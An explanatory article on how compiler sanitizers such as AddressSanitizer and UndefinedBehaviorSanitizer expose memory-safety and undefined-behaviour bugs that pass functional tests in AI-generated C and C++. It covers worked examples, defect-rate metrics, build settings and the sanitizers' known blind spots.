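# Sanitizers and the hidden memory and undefined-behaviour bugs in AI-generated C and C++

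## Why C and C++ programs can pass their tests and still be defective

C and C++ leave it to the programmer to keep every memory access inside the right block and every calculation inside the range of its type. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists operating systems, browsers, network services and document parsers among the software that still depends on these languages. A sanitizer is a compiler option, backed by a runtime library, that adds checks to a program and reports certain errors as they happen.

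Language models, the systems behind AI coding assistants, now write C and C++. People usually judge this code with functional tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected output. But a C or C++ program can produce every expected output and still break the rules of the language while running. Sanitizers can partly show how often model-written code does this.

### Undefined behaviour

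*Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, Svoboda's draft paper for the C standards committee, starts from the standard's definition of undefined behaviour as what follows from an erroneous construct or erroneous data "for which this document imposes no requirements". The compiler need not reject the program, and the program need not stop. Any result is allowed, including the one the programmer wanted. Undefined behaviour is therefore looser than implementation-defined behaviour, where each compiler must choose a behaviour and document it.

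The gap in the standard is mostly deliberate. Suppose an array `a` has five elements and a program runs `a[x] = 0`. For the standard to guarantee any result when `x` is 42, the program would have to keep track of the size of every array and check `x` before every such write. C's designers wanted speed and simple compilers, so they left it to the programmer to keep `x` within bounds.

Compilers rely on that duty when they optimise code. In the LLVM Project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011), Chris Lattner explains that a compiler may replace the test `X+1 > X` with "true" for signed integers, because the test can only fail if the addition overflows, and signed overflow is undefined. Assuming no overflow also lets the compiler treat a loop running while `i <= N` as ending after exactly N+1 iterations, which allows further speed-ups. Dividing by zero,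 shifting a 32-bit value by 32 or more places and dereferencing a null pointer are undefined too.

A program with a flaw of this kind can have undefined behaviour on some runs and not others. According to Svoboda, the committee's study group holds that a program that reads `x` from the user and writes to `a[x]` behaves as the standard prescribes until somebody types a number outside the array's bounds. A test suite that never supplies such a number doesn't trigger the undefined behaviour, so it can't detect the flaw.

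### The main memory-safety errors

Memory-safety errors are the undefined behaviour that attackers care about most. A spatial error is an access outside an object's bounds, and a temporal error is an access outside its lifetime. Reading memory before it has been set is slightly different because the memory itself is valid, but Hou and colleagues, like most others, group it with these two. The identifying numbers below come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

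| Error | One line of code | CWE number |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (spatial) | `int a[N]; a[N] = 0;` | CWE-787 for a write, CWE-125 for a read |
| Use after free (temporal) | `free(p); *p = 1;` | CWE-416 |
| Double free (temporal) | `free(p); free(p);` | CWE-415 |
| Uninitialised read | `int n; printf("%d", n);` | CWE-457 |

The first line is wrong because the valid indices of `a` run from 0 to N−1. The second and third are wrong because `free` has already returned the block at `p` to the allocator, the library code that gives out memory.

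Each of these errors can occur without a visible symptom. Most Linux systems use the allocator in the C library glibc, whose wiki explains that freed memory generally stays with the process for reuse. A read after `free` can therefore still find the old value, unless the allocator has written its own list pointers there or allocated the block again. An uninitialised read returns whatever the memory last held, which in a short test run is often a harmless zero. Double frees are more likely to be caught, because glibc checks for common forms of heap corruption and ends the process if it finds any, but most of these checks are heuristic and miss some corruption.

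### Two defects that pass their tests

This function is supposed to return a copy of a string:

```c
char *copy_name(const char *s) {
    char *p = malloc(strlen(s));
    strcpy(p, s);
    return p;
}
```

C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, which `strlen` does not count but `strcpy` copies. For "Hello, world", which has 12 characters, the function requests 12 bytes and writes 13. It should request `strlen(s) + 1` bytes.

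A test that compares the copy with the original still passes on an ordinary 64-bit Linux machine. In glibc's source code, the allocator adds 8 bytes for bookkeeping to each request and rounds the sum up to a multiple of 16, with a minimum of 32. A 12-byte request therefore gets a 32-byte block, as does every request from 0 to 24 bytes. The program can use 24 of those bytes, so the stray zero lands in padding that nothing else uses. According to the Linux man page *malloc_usable_size(3)*, programmers should not rely on this excess, and writing to it is unsupported.

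A string of 24 characters leaves no padding, so the terminating zero lands in the field where the allocator stores the size of the next block. On the usual little-endian processors, it overwrites the lowest byte of that field, which also holds a flag for whether the preceding block is in use. The same happens at 40 characters, 56, and every 16 after that. A dozen ordinary names in a test file would probably include none of these lengths. On a 32-bit system, the original 12-character string is enough to cause the overwrite, because a request for 12 bytes gets exactly 12.

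The other example is a single line from binary search, the method of finding an entry in a sorted array by halving the range again and again:

```c
int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
```

With `lo` at 10 and `hi` at 20, the result is 15, and the line works for any array that a normal test would build. But a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. When `lo` is 1.5 billion and `hi` is 1.6 billion, both fit but their sum of 3.1 billion does not, so the addition is undefined behaviour. On hardware that wraps around, the sum becomes −1,194,967,296 and the "midpoint" is −597,483,648 instead of 1.55 billion. Using that midpoint as an array index then causes an out-of-bounds access as well.

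Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this bug had gone undetected for about nine years in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library, and for two decades in a textbook version whose author had proved it correct and tested it. Triggering it takes an array of about a billion elements, which was inconceivable when the textbook came out. In Java, the negative index at least raises an exception.

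One repair is `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, which avoids computing the large sum. Another is to convert both numbers to unsigned before adding, since unsigned arithmetic has a defined result and 3.1 billion fits. Bloch's first repair for C and C++ was still wrong under the standard because signed overflow is undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

AddressSanitizer reports the stray byte and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer the overflowing sum, provided that a run reaches them with the right values.

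### Why comparing outputs misses them

A test that compares outputs checks only the answer, not how the program computed it. Memory layout hid the mistake in the string example, and the choice of inputs hid the one in the midpoint example. The compiler can also hide mistakes.

Svoboda gives the example `x = (x * 4) / 4`, where `x` is 2,000,000,000. If `x` is a signed integer, the compiler may cancel the multiplication and division and leave `x` unchanged, which is the result a test would expect. A build that performs both steps on wrapping hardware would produce −147,483,648, so whether the test passes depends on a compiler choice that the programmer never sees.

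Conversely, a bug can stay hidden until the code is compiled at a higher optimisation level. Programmers sometimes write `if (x + 1 > x) x++;` to increase `x` only when there is room. At a low optimisation level, the check may work as intended. At a higher one, the compiler can treat the condition as always true and delete it, for the reason Lattner gave. Svoboda notes that such bugs often do not appear at the low levels programmers use during development, so they can get past many tests. Programmers then tend to blame the optimiser, although the code was already defective.

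Memory errors can also escape tests because their effects are delayed. *The Sanitizers Handbook* (Ali, 2026) describes programs that pass every unit and integration test but fail hours later, for instance after the allocator has given a freed region to another part of the program. The crash often points to the code that received the damaged memory, long after the code that caused the damage has finished. A test that exits after a few milliseconds rarely runs long enough to expose such a failure.

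### Why this matters for security

Tests mostly use inputs that a cooperative user might supply. An attacker looks for the other kind, and can try many of them.

Writing a single byte out of bounds can be enough to make a program exploitable. Evans (2014), writing for Google's security team Project Zero, recalls a 1998 post to the Bugtraq mailing list that showed how one zero byte, written just past the current stack frame, could let an attacker run their own code. In 2014 his colleague Tavis Ormandy disclosed a bug in glibc that wrote one zero byte past the end of a heap block, the same error as in `copy_name`. Evans built a working exploit for it, although many people had doubted that this was possible because the allocator had gained protections since 1998.

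In Project Zero's *Chrome OS exploit* (2016), an outside researcher started from a one-byte overflow in a DNS library, the code that looks up internet addresses, and used it as one step in a chain that ended with full control of the system. *A single byte write opened a root execution exploit* (2016) concludes that a flaw can be useful to an attacker even if it looks limited or harmless at first.

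A bug reported by a sanitizer matters for security only when the flawed code handles input from untrusted sources. An overflow in a contest solution that runs once on its author's laptop endangers nobody. Functional tests do not distinguish between these cases.

### Fuzzing and other ways to look for such errors

Because these bugs show up only on the right input, one remedy is fuzzing, which means running a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has continuously fuzzed open-source software since 2016, using builds with sanitizers switched on. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz covered more than 1,000 projects and had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2025.

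ARVO is a dataset of reproducible memory-safety bugs from OSS-Fuzz. It contains 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 C and C++ projects. Each comes with an input that triggers the crash, and researchers can rebuild both the vulnerable and the fixed version of the code. They can therefore ask a model to write code where people once made a known mistake, then run the result on the old crash input.

Two other methods need no test inputs. Static analysis searches source code for suspect patterns without running it. Bounded model checking translates the program into logical formulas and uses a solver to check all inputs for violations, with loops unrolled a fixed number of times. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a clean result from this method covers only what happens within that limit.

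### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The central measure of hidden bugs is the defect rate among passing programs, which is the share of programs passing all their functional tests that still trigger a sanitizer report or a known crash. This is the risk someone takes by accepting code because it passes its tests.

Studies also report two other figures. One is the defect rate among all programs, which is the share of everything the model wrote that is defective, whether or not it passes the tests. The other is the share of all tasks solved both correctly and securely, meaning that the program passes both the functional tests and the security test. When the model writes one solution per task, papers call the second figure secure-pass@1, and they call the share that passes the functional tests, regardless of security, pass@1.

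The numbers in this table are invented. Each model writes one program for each of 100 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all functional tests | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Pass, but defective | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Fail, and defective | 4 | 28 | 5 |
| **Defect rate among passing programs** | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| **Defect rate among all programs** | 20% | 30% | 8% |
| **Solved correctly and securely** | 64% | 38% | 17% |

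Which model does best depends on the rate being compared. Model A solves the most tasks correctly, yet one in five of its passing programs is defective. Model B writes the most defective code overall, but functional tests catch nearly all of it. Model C has the lowest defect rate among all programs, possibly because most of its code fails to compile and a program that never runs cannot trigger a sanitizer report.

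When the security test is also what defines a defect, the central rate follows from the two pass figures:

defect rate among passing programs = 1 − (secure-pass@1 ÷ pass@1)

For Model A that is 1 − 64/80, or 20%. Readers cannot calculate this figure from a study that gives only secure-pass@1, because a low value may just mean that the model fails most of the tasks.

The percentage of programs that sanitizers flag can differ considerably depending on which programs are counted. In Mahmud and colleagues' data, the same flagged programs make up 9.3% of the model-written programs that compiled and 15.5% of those that ran at least one test. Both groups include programs that did not pass their tests.

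## How sanitizers detect errors while a program runs

A sanitizer's reports depend on the checks that the compiler inserts into the program. AddressSanitizer (ASan), the most widely used sanitizer, checks for out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory. Google released it in 2011, and *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes the design that compilers still follow. A compiler module adds a check before each memory access, and a runtime library replaces `malloc` and `free` and prints the error reports.

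### How AddressSanitizer keeps track of memory

ASan keeps a record, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may use. Each shadow byte describes a group of eight bytes of the program's memory. One byte is enough because `malloc` returns addresses that are multiples of eight, so a block always begins at the start of a group and only its last group can be partly in use. Each group therefore has nine possible states, in which the first k bytes are usable, for k from 0 to 8, and the rest are not.

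| Shadow byte | Meaning for its group of eight bytes |
|---|---|
| 0 | All eight are usable |
| 1 to 7 | Only the first 1 to 7 are usable |
| Negative | None is usable, and the value gives the reason, such as freed memory |

A shift and an addition give the location of the shadow byte:

shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset

Shifting right by three places divides the address by eight and drops the remainder. The offset is usually fixed for each platform. Serebryany and colleagues used 2^44 on 64-bit systems, while Apple's *AddressSanitizer.cpp*, a copy of a later LLVM source file, uses the smaller 0x7FFF8000 for x86-64 processors. Older tools such as Valgrind find the shadow address through a table, which requires an extra memory read each time. ASan avoids the table by reserving an eighth of the address space.

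If two objects sat side by side, a write past the end of one would land in the other, and ASan would miss the error because both are marked usable. ASan therefore puts a gap, called a redzone, between them. Its `malloc` reserves extra space around each block and poisons it, or marks it unusable in shadow memory. The compiler does the same for arrays on the stack. A local array `char a[10]` gets a 32-byte redzone in front and a slightly larger one behind. The array's own shadow bytes are 00 for the first eight bytes and 02 for the remaining two. The compiler also adds redzones to global variables, and the runtime library poisons them when the program starts.

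ASan's `free` poisons the whole block and puts it in a queue called the quarantine instead of making it available for reuse. The oldest blocks leave the queue first, and in the 2012 version it held 256 MB by default. While a block is in the queue, any access to it through an old pointer hits poisoned memory.

### The check before each access

For an access of one, two or four bytes, the compiler inserts code equivalent to this:

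```c
signed char k = *(signed char *)((addr >> 3) + offset);
if (k != 0 && (addr & 7) + size > k)
    report_error(addr);
```

The expression `addr & 7` is the remainder when the address is divided by eight, so it gives the position of the access within its group. If k is negative, the comparison is always true. An eight-byte access needs a whole group, so the check the compiler inserts only tests whether k is zero.

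`copy_name` requests a 12-byte block for "Hello, world". The first eight bytes are usable, and so are the first four of the next eight, so the block's shadow bytes are 00 04. If the function copies the string in a loop, one byte at a time, the final letter goes to offset 11, which is position 3 in the second group. ASan allows the write because 3 + 1 does not exceed 4. The terminating zero goes to offset 12, which is position 4. Because 4 + 1 exceeds 4, ASan reports a heap buffer overflow before the write happens.

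For example, if the block starts at 0x502000000010, offset 12 is at 0x50200000001c. Dividing that address by eight and adding 0x7FFF8000 gives the shadow address 0x0a047fff8003, which holds the byte 04. The shadow bytes record the size the program requested, so padding no longer hides the mistake.

The original function calls `strcpy`, a C library function that the compiler does not rebuild. ASan handles such functions by interposition, which means its runtime library replaces common library functions with versions that check the memory before using it.

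### Reading a report

For the loop version of `copy_name`, an abridged report would look like this, with invented line numbers:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x50200000001c
WRITE of size 1 at 0x50200000001c thread T0
    #0 copy_name names.c:7
    #1 main names.c:15
0x50200000001c is located 0 bytes after 12-byte region
    [0x502000000010,0x50200000001c)
allocated by thread T0 here:
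    #0 malloc
    #1 copy_name names.c:4
    #2 main names.c:15
Shadow bytes around the buggy address:
=>0x502000000000: fa fa 00[04]fa fa fa fa
```

The opening lines give the type of error, the address, the size of the access, and whether it was a read or a write. The numbered lines are the call stack, with the innermost function first. "0 bytes after" a 12-byte region means that the program accessed the first byte past the end, which usually indicates an off-by-one mistake. The second stack shows where the program allocated the block. It is the more useful stack here because line 4 allocates too little memory, while line 7 only copies the string.

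In the last row, the brackets mark the shadow byte that failed the check. The value `fa` stands for a heap redzone and is negative when read as a signed byte.

A report on the use of freed memory has one more stack trace, which shows where the program freed it. LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, includes a sample report from a program that deletes an array of 100 integers and then reads element 1. The report places the address 4 bytes inside a 400-byte region and shows where the program read, freed and allocated the array.

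ASan ends the program with a non-zero exit code at the first error it detects. According to LLVM, this makes the generated code about 5% smaller and faster, and it avoids later reports that may be misleading because the program has already corrupted its memory. ASan therefore reports at most one memory error per run, however many the program contains.

### Whether to trust a report, and what it costs

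Serebryany and colleagues state that ASan has no false positives, though they had to remove some during development. One came from load widening, an optimisation in which the compiler sometimes fetched two fields of a structure of three one-byte fields with a single four-byte read. ASan flagged the fourth byte although the source code was correct, so the developers partly disabled the optimisation in ASan builds.

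According to LLVM's manual, users should treat an unexpected report as real. The exception is reports from overflow checks on containers such as `std::vector`, which can be false alarms when only part of the program is instrumented. For most code, a report is therefore strong evidence that the run broke the language's rules. Hou and colleagues build on this in REVELIO, where language models propose possible bugs and the system accepts a bug only if it finds an input that triggers a sanitizer.

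On the C and C++ programs of SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of speed benchmarks, ASan slowed execution by 73% on average. Two text-processing programs slowed the most, taking about 2.6 times as long. Total memory use rose to 3.37 times the original, but one program needed only 1.4 times as much, while another went from 17 MB to 371 MB. Most of the increase came from redzones, so memory use grows most in programs that allocate many small blocks. These measurements exclude the quarantine, which adds a constant amount.

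ASan also found three bugs in the benchmark programs. In the first ten months of regular testing on Google's Chromium browser, it found over 300 more, of which 210 were uses of freed heap memory and 73 were heap buffer overflows. The two major sources of these reports were fuzzing and Chromium's existing unit tests, which developers reran on an instrumented build.

### UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer

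UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) mostly needs no record of memory. Whether an addition overflows depends only on the two numbers, so the compiler can put the whole test next to the operation. For the midpoint line in the binary search example, the instrumented code amounts to this:

```c
int sum;
if (__builtin_add_overflow(lo, hi, &sum))
    report_overflow(lo, hi);
int mid = sum / 2;
```

The built-in function adds the two numbers and returns true if the result does not fit. With `lo` at 1.5 billion and `hi` at 1.6 billion, the program prints a line such as this one:

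```
search.c:4:19: runtime error: signed integer overflow:
1500000000 + 1600000000 cannot be represented in type 'int'
```

The numbers after the file name are the line and column.

The option `-fsanitize=undefined` switches on a group of checks. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* lists them, and the table sorts the main ones by subject.

| Subject | What the group checks |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | Signed overflow, division by zero, shifts by a negative or too large amount |
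| Pointers | Null or misaligned pointers, pointer arithmetic that overflows, calls through a function pointer of the wrong type |
| Bounds | An index outside an array whose size the compiler can determine, or an access beyond an object whose size the optimiser can determine |
| Values | A `bool` that is neither true nor false, an `enum` value out of range, a floating-point number too large for the integer type it is converted to |
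| Control flow | A C++ function that ends without returning its promised value, or execution of code marked as unreachable |

The bounds check covers `a[x]` when the declaration is `int a[5]`. It generally can't cover a pointer that comes from another function, because the compiler can't determine how much memory it points to. ASan handles that case with its shadow bytes.

The group leaves out unsigned overflow, which is not undefined, so the unsigned repair of the midpoint produces no report. It also leaves out implicit conversions that lose data or change a number's sign, which are often mistakes but are not undefined. Dividing a floating-point number by zero is undefined in the standards, but Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, gives it a defined result, so the group omits that check too. The group also omits `vptr`, which detects the use of a C++ object as the wrong type or outside its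 lifetime, and `local-bounds`, a stricter bounds check. A programmer can switch on each of these checks by name.

Unlike ASan, UBSan by default prints most errors and lets the program continue. In the midpoint example, UBSan would print its message, and the program would continue with the negative midpoint and perhaps crash at the array access. If it doesn't crash, it can finish with exit code 0. The compiler option `-fno-sanitize-recover` makes the program stop at the first error. `-fsanitize-trap` replaces the message with an instruction that halts the program, so the build doesn't need the runtime library. The Gentoo Wiki gives the setting `UBSAN_OPTIONS=halt_on_error=1` for programs that are already compiled.

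### MemorySanitizer

ASan does not detect reads of uninitialised memory, because the bytes lie inside a live object and ASan's shadow memory marks them as usable. MemorySanitizer (MSan) instead records whether the program has set each bit of memory. When the program copies a value or calculates with it, MSan carries this record over to the result.

According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* manual, the tool reports an error when an uninitialised value decides a branch, serves as an address, goes into or out of a function call, or reaches certain C library functions. Copying such a value does not trigger a report, because programs often do so harmlessly, as when they copy a structure with unused padding between its fields. In the manual's example, a program allocates ten integers, sets only element 5 and then runs `if (a[argc])`. With no command-line arguments, `argc` is 1, so the branch depends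 on element 1, which was never set.

A program can use an uninitialized value far from where it should have set that value. MSan's origin tracking option records where the memory came from and which stores the value passed through. This slows the program by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.

MSan is harder to use than ASan because it needs instrumented builds of the program and every library it uses. If an uninstrumented library fills a buffer, MSan has no record of those writes and may report the buffer as uninitialised. To compensate, LLVM's runtime library replaces more than 70 common C library functions, but a C++ program usually needs an instrumented copy of the C++ standard library too.

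### ThreadSanitizer

ThreadSanitizer (TSan) looks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes, and nothing in the program fixes the order. A data race is undefined behaviour in both C and C++. TSan's method uses a relation called "happens before". Creating a thread, waiting for it to finish, or releasing a lock that another thread then takes ensures that the operations before that point happen before those after it. *Efficient Timestamping for Sampling-based Race Detection* (Zhang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as the de facto approach to finding races quickly.

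Data race detectors usually track the order of events across threads with vector clocks. Each thread keeps its own counter and, for each other thread, the latest counter value known to have come earlier. Synchronising passes these values from one thread to another.

In the example program in LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer*, the main thread starts a second thread and then sets a global variable to 43, while the second thread sets it to 42. Suppose the main thread's counter is 5 when it creates the second thread. The second thread's list of counters starts with 5 for the main thread, whose own counter then moves on to 6. When the main thread writes 43, TSan stores 6 with that write. When the second thread writes 42, TSan compares the stored 6 with the 5 in the second thread's list. The 5 is lower, which means that nothing orders the two writes, so TSan reports a race. If the main thread had waited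 for the second thread to finish before writing, the main thread's list would have included the second thread's counter, and TSan would not have reported a race.

TSan can report the race even if the two writes happened far apart in time and did no damage on that run. But both accesses must occur during the run, and some occur only under unusual timing. The current version has an optional adaptive delay feature, which inserts short pauses around synchronisation to make unusual orderings more likely. By default, TSan lets the program continue after an error and changes its exit code to 66.

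### LeakSanitizer

LeakSanitizer (LSan) checks for leaks when the program ends. It stops all threads and looks for pointers in global variables, stacks, processor registers and thread-local storage. It follows those pointers to heap blocks, then follows any pointers in those blocks to further blocks. MaskRay (2023), a blog on compilers and linkers, compares this to mark-and-sweep garbage collection. Any block that LSan can't reach this way is a leak, because the program can no longer free it.

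On Linux, ASan runs this check by default, which affects defect counts. A leak wastes memory, but it is neither undefined behaviour nor a memory-safety error. A short program that calls `copy_name`, prints the result and then loses the pointer can still trigger a sanitizer report after someone fixes the buffer size.

### Valgrind and compute-sanitizer

The sanitizers described so far need the source code and a fresh build. Valgrind instead takes an ordinary executable, translates its machine code piece by piece as the program runs, and adds checks to the translation. Its main tool, Memcheck, replaces `malloc` and `free` and tracks uninitialised values, so it covers heap errors, uninitialised reads and leaks in one run. Serebryany and colleagues point out that it cannot reliably find overflows in stack arrays or global variables. The compiler has already fixed where these variables lie, so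 Memcheck cannot add redzones around them.

Sanitizers built for the CPU do not check code that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). NVIDIA supplies compute-sanitizer for programs written in CUDA, its extension of C++ for its own GPUs. The tool inserts checks into the GPU machine code when the program loads that code, so the program does not need to be rebuilt, although compiling with `-lineinfo` lets the reports give source lines. The default tool, memcheck, looks for out-of-bounds and misaligned accesses. Racecheck looks for conflicting accesses to the fast memory that a group of threads shares, initcheck for reads of device memory that the program has not initialized, and synccheck for misuse of the barriers at which threads wait for one another.

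### Costs and combinations

The ASan memory figure in this table is the one from 2012, and the Valgrind slowdown is from Red Hat's *Memory error checking in C and C++* (2021). The other numbers are typical values from LLVM's manuals, including an old edition of LLVM's *LeakSanitizer*. Actual overhead varies widely between programs.

| Tool | Running time | Memory | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
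| ASan | 2× | 3.4× | Exits |
| UBSan | Small increase | No figure given | Mostly continues |
| MSan | 3× | 2×, or 3× with origin tracking | Exits |
| TSan | 5× to 15× | 5× to 10× | Continues |
| LSan, within ASan | No extra slowdown | No figure given | Reports at the end |
| Valgrind | 20× to 50× | No figure given | Continues |

ASan, MSan and TSan each fill shadow memory with a different kind of record, so no two of them can share a build, according to cppcheatsheet, a reference site for C++ programmers. UBSan and LSan can both be combined with ASan. Checking a program for everything in the table therefore takes at least three builds: one with ASan, LSan and UBSan, one with MSan, and one with TSan.

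*C, C++ Compiler Sanitizers*, a guide from the C and C++ package manager Conan, advises rebuilding all dependencies for MSan and generally for TSan too, which adds work. For testing thousands of small single-threaded programs, there are good practical reasons to choose ASan with UBSan, even though they may miss uninitialised reads.

### A build for testing generated code

For a C++ program in a single file, this command produces such a build:

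```
clang++ -g -O1 -fno-omit-frame-pointer \
    -fsanitize=address,undefined -fno-sanitize-recover=all \
    solution.cpp -o solution
```

| Flag | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `-g` | Stores file names and line numbers for the reports |
| `-O1` | Applies light optimisation, so that the instrumented program runs at a reasonable speed |
| `-fno-omit-frame-pointer` | Keeps a register that makes the call stacks in reports more complete |
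| `-fsanitize=address,undefined` | Adds ASan and the UBSan group, and on Linux also LSan |
| `-fno-sanitize-recover=all` | Stops the program with an error code at the first UBSan report |
| `-o solution` | Names the finished program |

A higher optimisation level would make the program run faster, but it can remove some of the errors the build is meant to find. Serebryany and colleagues placed ASan's step last in the optimiser, so a memory access the optimiser has already deleted gets no check. If a project compiles and links in separate steps, both steps need the `-fsanitize` option.

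The evaluator then runs the program on the same inputs as in the functional test:

```
ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0 UBSAN_OPTIONS=print_stacktrace=1 \
    ./solution < test.txt
```

The first setting turns off leak detection, so that leaks do not count as memory-safety errors. The second adds a call stack to UBSan's one-line messages. Time limits need to allow for the slowdown. Limits on virtual memory, common in systems that judge programming contests, need to be removed because ASan reserves more than 16 terabytes of address space at startup on 64-bit machines, nearly all of which it never uses.

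LLVM's developers warn against shipping programs built with AddressSanitizer (ASan) to users. They wrote the ASan runtime for testing, and linking it into a released program may make that program less secure.

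## What sanitizers miss

A sanitizer report proves that a particular error occurred in a particular build on a particular input, but it doesn't prove which line is at fault. *RootSink* (2026) calls the bad access in a report the sink, and the earlier mistake that enabled it the root cause. In one of its examples, the sink is a read inside a copying function and the root cause is an incomplete check. When a model adds a function to a large project, a report may therefore point to old code when the mistake is in the new code, or the reverse.

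A clean run does not rule out bugs. Sanitizers and Valgrind report violations only on the paths an execution takes, as *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) points out. They can also miss a bug in code that does run. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a possible data race in Firefox where a recorded browser run went through the relevant code without an ASan error. ASan does not check for races, and only a comparison with the repaired source showed the missing synchronisation.

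### How many tests it takes

Suppose a random test triggers a bug with probability p. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test finds the bug is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one input in 10,000 triggers a bug, a hundred random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9999^100). It takes about 6,900 tests to have a 50% chance and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second can run 30,000 in half a minute, but a benchmark with a handful of tests per task will almost certainly miss the bug.

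If 1,000 programs each contained one such bug, an evaluator running 100 tests per program would flag about ten of them and report a defect rate of 1%, although the true rate would be 100%. With ten tests per program, the evaluator would flag about one. A small test suite can miss even common bugs. If a quarter of all inputs trigger a bug, ten random tests will all miss it about 6% of the time.

People choose test inputs deliberately rather than at random. A good tester includes empty inputs and maximum sizes, which makes some bugs far easier to find than the formula suggests. Ten near-copies of one ordinary case are only slightly more likely to expose a bug than a single test.

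A sanitizer makes some bugs more likely to be detected but doesn't help with others. In an ordinary build, only a few string lengths make `copy_name` damage the allocator's records, but under ASan every string triggers a report. Triggering the midpoint bug requires a huge array, with or without UBSan.

### Errors that run without a report

Sanitizers miss some errors even when a test executes them. *Sanitizers' Blind Spots* (Li) attributes these misses to design limits, compiler optimisation and bugs in the sanitizers. For ordinary code, ASan's design limits matter most, and a few lines can trigger each one.

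ASan puts redzones around whole objects but not between the fields of a struct, because extra gaps would change the memory layout that other code relies on. This function copies a name into an eight-byte field:

```c
struct user { char name[8]; int is_admin; };

void set_name(struct user *u, const char *s) {
    char *p = u->name;
    while ((*p++ = *s++)) ;
}
```

The function writes the ninth letter of a long name into `is_admin`, making it non-zero. The struct occupies 12 bytes, so ASan reports nothing until the name has 12 letters and the terminating zero falls outside the struct. If the function had written to `u->name[i]`, UBSan's bounds check could have caught the error, but that check does not cover `p`.

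Clang has an option that adds padding between fields, and LLVM's test *intra-object-overflow.cpp* uses it to catch an overflow within a C++ object. Normal ASan builds don't add this padding. In *Buildling with/without AddressSanitizer causes divergent execution behaviour*, a thread on LLVM's mailing list, a developer describes an out-of-bounds write that ASan missed, apparently because there was no padding between the fields. ASan reported only a later use of freed memory.

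Redzones also have a limited width, so an access can jump over one:

```c
void put(int *a, int i) { a[i] = 7; }
```

Suppose `a` points to a block of ten integers, and ASan places another block of ten integers 64 bytes after the start of the first. Writes to `a[10]` through `a[15]` hit the redzone, so ASan reports them. Writes to `a[16]` through `a[25]` are further out of bounds, but they land in the second block, which is valid memory, so ASan doesn't report them.

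Freed memory has a similar problem once its block leaves the quarantine:

```c
char *p = malloc(100);
free(p);
free_many_other_blocks();
char *q = malloc(100);   /* may get the same block */
*p = 1;                  /* may change *q */
```

When the allocator reuses the block for `q`, ASan marks it as usable again. *LiteRSan* (2025) explains that this erases the evidence that `p` is stale. A contest solution that runs for a second rarely frees enough memory to fill the quarantine, so this gap matters mostly for servers and other long-running programs.

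Uninitialised reads are a more likely problem in small programs:

```c
int sum(const int *a, int n) {
    int total;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
    return total;
}
```

If the uninitialized `total` happens to start at zero, the answer is correct. Neither ASan nor UBSan checks for uninitialized reads. MSan does, but it needs its own build. *CombiSan* presents a research sanitizer that covers all three tools' errors in one run. It slowed execution on eight fuzzing targets by a factor of 4.7, compared with 7.9 for running ASan and UBSan together and then MSan. Without such a tool, developers often run only one sanitizer, if any.

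C++ containers have a gap of their own. A `std::vector` usually allocates more memory than its elements need, so that it can grow:

```cpp
std::vector<int> v;
v.reserve(8);
v[6] = 42;
```

The vector has room for eight integers but still contains none, because the programmer wrote `reserve` where the code needed `resize`. Writing 42 to `v[6]` stays inside the allocated block, and reading `v[6]` afterwards returns 42, so a test can pass. In *Finding Container Overflow Bugs*, Serebryany (2014) lists this access among those that ASan cannot detect without annotations, which are calls in the library's code that tell ASan which part of the block is in use.

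LLVM's C++ library, libc++, enables these annotations for vectors by default. GCC's library, libstdc++, needs the flag `-D_GLIBCXX_SANITIZE_VECTOR`, according to Trail of Bits' *Sanitize your C++ containers* (2024). Clang on Linux normally uses GCC's library, so a build with only `-fsanitize=address,undefined` reports no error for the three lines above.

The same weakness affects any program that requests one large block of memory and divides it up itself. *MallocSan* (2026) describes CMASan, an extension of ASan for such custom allocators, but users still have to help it classify the allocator's functions. The code review paper includes a case from the font library FreeType in which a debugger showed an index outside the valid range. ASan reported nothing because the program had allocated more memory than it needed.

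*UBfuzz* (Li and Su, 2024) counts 219 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C17 standard, and sanitizers have no check for many of them. When the paper was written, for example, no sanitizer detected the subtraction of two pointers to different objects.

### When the compiler removes the bug first

The optimiser can delete a faulty operation before ASan or MSan adds its check. Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look UB*, give this case among others:

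```c
char *p = malloc(8);
free(p);
free(p);
```

In one double-free example, Clang removes the allocation and both calls to `free` because nothing uses the memory. ASan detects double frees by replacing `free`, so it misses this one because the compiled program never calls `free`. In another example, a call to `memset` clears five bytes of a four-byte struct. Clang shortens the call to four bytes, which fixes the overflow, so ASan doesn't report it.

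To find such cases, Isemann and colleagues generated random programs and looked for those that produced a sanitizer report when compiled without optimisation but not with it. They found 17 optimisations that remove reports in Clang 14 and five in GCC 12.1. Of the 17 in Clang, 14 affected only ASan. Both compilers have had several releases since, so these counts are better evidence of what the method can find than of how current compilers behave.

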